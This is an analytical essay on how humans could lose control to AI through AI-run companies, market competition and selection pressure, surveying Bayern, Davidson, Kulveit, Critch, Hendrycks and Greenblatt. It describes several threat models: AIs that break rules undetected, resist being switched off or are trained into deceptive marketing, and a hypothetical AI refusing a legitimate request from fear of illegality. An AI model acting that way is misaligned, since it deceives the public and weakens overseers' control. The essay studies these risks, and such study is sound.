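In articles published in 2014 and 2015, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how software could control a company that has no human members. A person sets up an LLC, writes an operating agreement that binds it to follow the software's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. If the law lets the company continue without members, the software can in effect own property and sign contracts. In 2018, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued that such companies would suit criminals and terrorists especially well. He doubted that American states would close the loophole,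 because they compete to attract company registrations.

Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the statutes, since legislators wrote them for companies that have members and courts would probably interpret them that way. This is a good reason to doubt that an ownerless company would survive a lawsuit. But it offers less protection against a company with a human owner or director who approves whatever the software proposes. Such a company could satisfy the law even if no one in it really understood what it was doing.

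In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that the law openly recognise a version of this arrangement. Humans would own an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AIs would run it. Every official act would need a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, so a court could trace a contract or payment to the human owners.

Kolt doubted that legal threats would move an AI that doesn't care about money. Arbel and colleagues answer that an AI with almost any lasting goal needs computing power, which costs money. A fine would leave the AIs running an A-corp with less to spend on it, so they would have reason to obey the law even if none of them valued it. Courts could then punish an A-corp, but it would have no employee who might refuse an order or go to the police. The public would have to rely on courts still being able to detect the offence and collect the fine.

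At the end of 2026, AI had replaced human work very unevenly. Software companies could already hand long jobs to AI agents, but governments still relied largely on taxes on people's wages and spending, and needed people to run their armies, police forces and courts. The argument from dependence is therefore mostly a forecast, and oil states are the best evidence for it so far.

### Would people still own the machines?

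Tom Davidson, who worked on both the review of agency theory and the Forethought report, doubts that any of this would leave humanity as a whole powerless. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that human wages would disappear, but argues that if AIs own nothing, all income would go to the people who own capital. AI advisers could invest it for them as well as any AI could invest for itself. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half. People would still have most of the money, and their spending would still shape what the economy and the culture produce.

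Most people own little capital, so Davidson expects a great concentration of power. He notes that this needs no coup, because the owners could let markets run while everyone else lost influence. He finds it hard to believe that the owners and rulers would lose power too, unless their AIs were misaligned. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to strike a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

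That is little comfort to anyone who hoped that people in general would keep control of AI the way voters, workers and customers have restrained companies. Davidson's objection to Kulveit and colleagues concerns the last few people at the top, and he largely accepts their case about everyone else. But he thinks that if people lost influence slowly, they would have time to understand what was happening and respond, with AI to help them. This is more persuasive if they start to respond while they still have money and votes that count. They may not start in time, because companies can use their profits to delay a response, as the tobacco companies did for half a century.

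In a comment on Davidson's essay, Kulveit agrees that people might own most things on paper. But property rights depend on the state to enforce them, so the state would matter more. He also expects a government's AIs to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in those taxes and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect the money in the king's name, but he no longer has any real say in how much they collect or how it is spent.

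Davidson asked why leaders would let AIs become loyal to the state rather than to them, and why they wouldn't notice and change the AIs' goals. Kulveit had already raised problems with both kinds of loyalty. If American government AIs obeyed the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist. If they obeyed the institution, he thinks, the humans in it would end up approving decisions they had not really made. As a middle course, AIs could answer to a legislature and the courts as well as to a president. But those bodies would need people who understood what the AIs were doing, much as Bonta's office needs its own expertise to oversee OpenAI.

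One commenter objected that kings were forced to give up their powers rather than losing them by drift. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and French revolutionaries guillotined Louis XVI. Later kings gave up power peacefully because they knew what had happened to earlier kings. On this reading, the right parallel is a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in the rest, which is closer to the standard fear about AI than to gradual disempowerment.

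The objection is right about how the change began, but some of the later change happened quietly. Queen Anne was the last British monarch to veto a bill, in 1708. Parliament never abolished the royal veto, but monarchs stopped using it. As Kulveit says, a ruler can keep a formal power long after losing the ability to exercise it. But at every stage, the power that monarchs lost went to other people, first to landowners and ministers and much later to voters, so the British crown is a poor precedent for humans losing power altogether.

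## Can competition remove human control even if each AI obeys?

People could lose control of AI even if every AI obeyed its owner, because competition between owners can push them all into an outcome that none of them wants. Scott Alexander, who later answered Chiang, described such traps in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If every farmer runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, they each earn $700.

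A farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra waste, while the other 999 farmers also lose $1 each. They all have the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, they are back to earning nothing. A voluntary pact doesn't help much, because each farmer does best by staying out while everyone else signs.

Alexander finds the same trap in many places. A garment maker might like to pay its workers more but would lose business to cheaper rivals. Governments also buy weapons because their neighbours do, and cut taxes and regulations to lure companies from each other. Competing for companies makes governments less reliable at restraining them.

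These traps haven't destroyed everything people value. Alexander gives several reasons: there are often resources to spare, human bodies have physical limits, and firms and politicians have to please customers and voters. People can also coordinate, for example by having a government require filters. He expects only coordination to keep working as technology improves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that this kind of despair comes from treating all competition as perfect, when most of it is looser than that. Under perfect competition, anyone who refuses to sacrifice something for an advantage loses to a competitor who sacrifices it.

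Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them 95 percent selfish would be enough for niceness to win. If 95 percent selfish means that a farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, it wouldn't be enough on the lake. The farmer would count the harm to neighbours from switching off the filter as a loss of about $50, against a gain of $299. To leave the filter on, the farmer would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents.

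### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks competition over AI could be a trap that nobody can escape by fixing one company at a time. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out its steps, and that resumes after a disturbance. For example, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

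In Critch's main story, software companies start selling programs that help managers run their firms, and the programs soon do most of the managers' work. Firms that use them negotiate faster and make better deals, so their rivals have to use them too. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with each other, and new factories full of robots can make almost anything. One company builds a program that does engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Critch calls the network a production web, and it can now run without input from outside companies.

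Banks are too slow for these companies, so they pay each other in digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. People get plenty of cheap goods, and antitrust cases depend mainly on showing harm to consumers, so it is hard to bring one against the companies. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen until humans die out.

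Critch then changes who automates first. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries grow rich by loosening their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The ending stays the same because firms under competitive pressure keep replacing whichever part of their work is slowest. Whether they automate management or engineering first, the other then holds them up.

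Critch wrote all the versions, so their common ending illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it. Paul Christiano, whose own scenario has AIs pursuing proxies too hard, doubted in the comments that the ending follows. He argued that a company aligned with its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then give the proceeds to its shareholders. People already produce and save a great deal under competitive pressure, mostly to get things they want. Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't warn the board that things were going badly, or put as much effort into securing food and oxygen as into building factories.

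Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls can compound, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That arithmetic applies only if nobody corrects the errors, but Critch also explained why people might stop correcting them. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The AI may warn that it will then serve the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may hinder.

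This is a better argument than the original story because it explains how an obedient AI could end up with less supervision than anyone wanted. If it is right, the outcome depends on how much a company loses by keeping the meetings. Christiano thinks preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little. Critch agrees about the long run, but thinks companies that ignored those values could gain a large advantage early on.

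### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a related argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The biologist Richard Lewontin showed that natural selection needs only a population whose members vary, pass on some of their traits and differ in how successfully they spread, so it can happen without DNA. Hendrycks expects AI to meet these conditions because many developers make different systems, they build new versions from old ones, and customers adopt some systems more than others.

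Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own traits at the expense of others, whether or not it intends any harm. He expects competition between firms to favour such AIs. A company that lets its AI act without waiting for approval can move faster than its rivals. An AI that breaks rules without getting caught may earn more than an honest one, and people will keep using an AI they find hard to switch off. Evolution also produced cooperation, often between relatives or animals that could return a favour. Hendrycks worries that AIs would have more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans, who would have little to offer them.

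Hendrycks thinks competition will force AI developers to select whatever sells, even though they choose which traits to copy. Dog breeders also chose traits, and they turned wolves into dogs that are mostly friendly and obedient. But breeders competing to win dog shows produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe.

Batu El and James Zou tested something close to this in October 2025, as Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* describes. They trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales test, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and the models misbehaved even when they were told to be truthful. However, El and Zou trained the models on the audience's approval, and a developer could also penalise lies. OpenAI gave up a planned release partly because the model was too deceptive. Developers can probably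 select against faults that embarrass them or annoy their customers. They have less reason to remove a trait that customers like but that harms other people, such as a talent for getting round regulations.

### Two teams, one of which keeps its humans in charge

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued about this online with David Krueger, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others. Like Davidson in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Greenblatt thought that powerful people would ask AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. He argued that if AIs did what their users wanted, shareholders, board members and politicians wouldn't have to coordinate, because each could vote against any arrangement that threatened their own power. He thought they could let AIs make nearly all the decisions as long as people still decided how to spend the profits.

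Krueger replied with a simple model. Two teams of humans and AIs compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The humans in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in team B ask for the same but insist on staying in charge. Krueger predicted that team A would survive and that its humans would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive. The question matters, because under Krueger's rule even a tiny handicap would finish team B in the first week. Without the rule, the result depends on how large the handicap is and how long it lasts. Suppose both teams start with the same resources, and that supervision cuts team B's growth from 10 percent a week to 9 percent. After *t* weeks, team A's share of the total is

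1.10^*t* / (1.10^*t* + 1.09^*t*).

That comes to about 62 percent after one year and 91 percent after five. The growth rates are invented, and no economy has ever grown nearly that fast. If they were yearly rates, team A would take 52 years to reach 62 percent. The table gives the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Team A's share after one year | Team A's share after five years |
|---|---|---|
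| Team A grows 10% a week and team B 9% | 62% | 91% |
| Team A grows 10% a week and team B 9.9% | 51% | 56% |
| Team B loses four weeks at the start, then both grow 10% a week | 59% | 59% |
| The law makes both teams supervise their AIs, so both grow 9% a week | 50% | 50% |
| Team A grows 10% a week and competes with nine teams like team B | 15% | 54% |

Team B also gets richer in every case. Even growing at 9 percent a week, it has about 88 times its original resources after a year. Its people could live very well with a shrinking share of the total, unless team A used its lead to attack them or take what they needed.

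Greenblatt thinks the third row is closest to the truth. Team B might need extra time to align its AI, but after that its AI could seek power just as team A's did and still answer to its humans in the end. In his example, two companies start up to three months apart, with either equally likely to be ahead. The more careful one stops for a month to work on alignment. It then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in a third of cases, and he guesses that its alignment work succeeds half the time. Its chance of winning with an AI it controls is therefore one in six, compared with one in two if alignment were already solved. If humans lost control this way, Greenblatt would blame misaligned AI rather than competition slowly pushing people aside.

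Krueger expects human supervision to remain a competitive disadvantage. He thinks that once an AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, a company that waits hours or weeks for people to make an informed decision will lose to one that doesn't. He is probably right about companies that ask people to approve every decision. An annual vote on how to spend the profits would slow a company far less, and it is the kind of control that Greenblatt has in mind. But people who look only once a year have to trust what the AI tells them about the rest of the year. Greenblatt's argument assumes that they can, because he is discussing AIs that do what their users want.

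Kulveit, who doubts that leaders really direct their institutions even now, imagines an honest AI telling someone that only a massive reform of government would stop people from losing power. The AI then refuses to help and offers mental health advice instead, because it runs under the government's supervision and helping might be illegal.

Owners might also give up control on purpose. According to Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen responded to *Gradual Disempowerment* by assuming that people would own every AI and therefore control it. Mowshowitz thinks many people will choose to let their AIs act independently, because independent AIs will do better. Some surely will, but for everyone to lose power, nearly all the rich and powerful would have to make that choice or lose to those who did, and they have more reason than anyone to avoid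 it. Greenblatt didn't think this should comfort ordinary people.

### When rules have stopped a race

The last two rows of the table depend on whether a law binds everyone. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, while most of Europe went on using them. American manufacturers feared that further limits would apply only to them, and in 1986 they supported an international agreement. Members of the protocol, signed the following year, agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members, which removed much of the advantage of staying out. Chemical companies found substitutes at a tolerable cost, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists sampled the air and traced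 much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon after the scientists published their findings.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much worse. It banned the development and production of biological weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. But breaking the treaty gave the Soviet Union no obvious advantage over the United States, which had given up its biological weapons in 1969 but still had nuclear ones.

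A limit on the size of data centres would be fairly easy to check, because the largest ones use as much electricity as a city. Checking that humans really supervise an AI would be harder, because an inspector could see that someone had approved a decision but not whether that person understood it. Mowshowitz expects many people to agree to act as fronts for AIs, and thinks that any rule requiring human oversight will come under extreme pressure as countries compete. A fixed waiting period before an AI's largest transactions took effect would be easier to enforce, since inspectors could check the records to see whether a company had waited, and it would delay every company equally. Countries that adopted such a rule could refuse to trade with AI companies based in countries that didn't, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with countries outside it. They would have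 to do this early, while those companies still needed customers in the countries with the rule.
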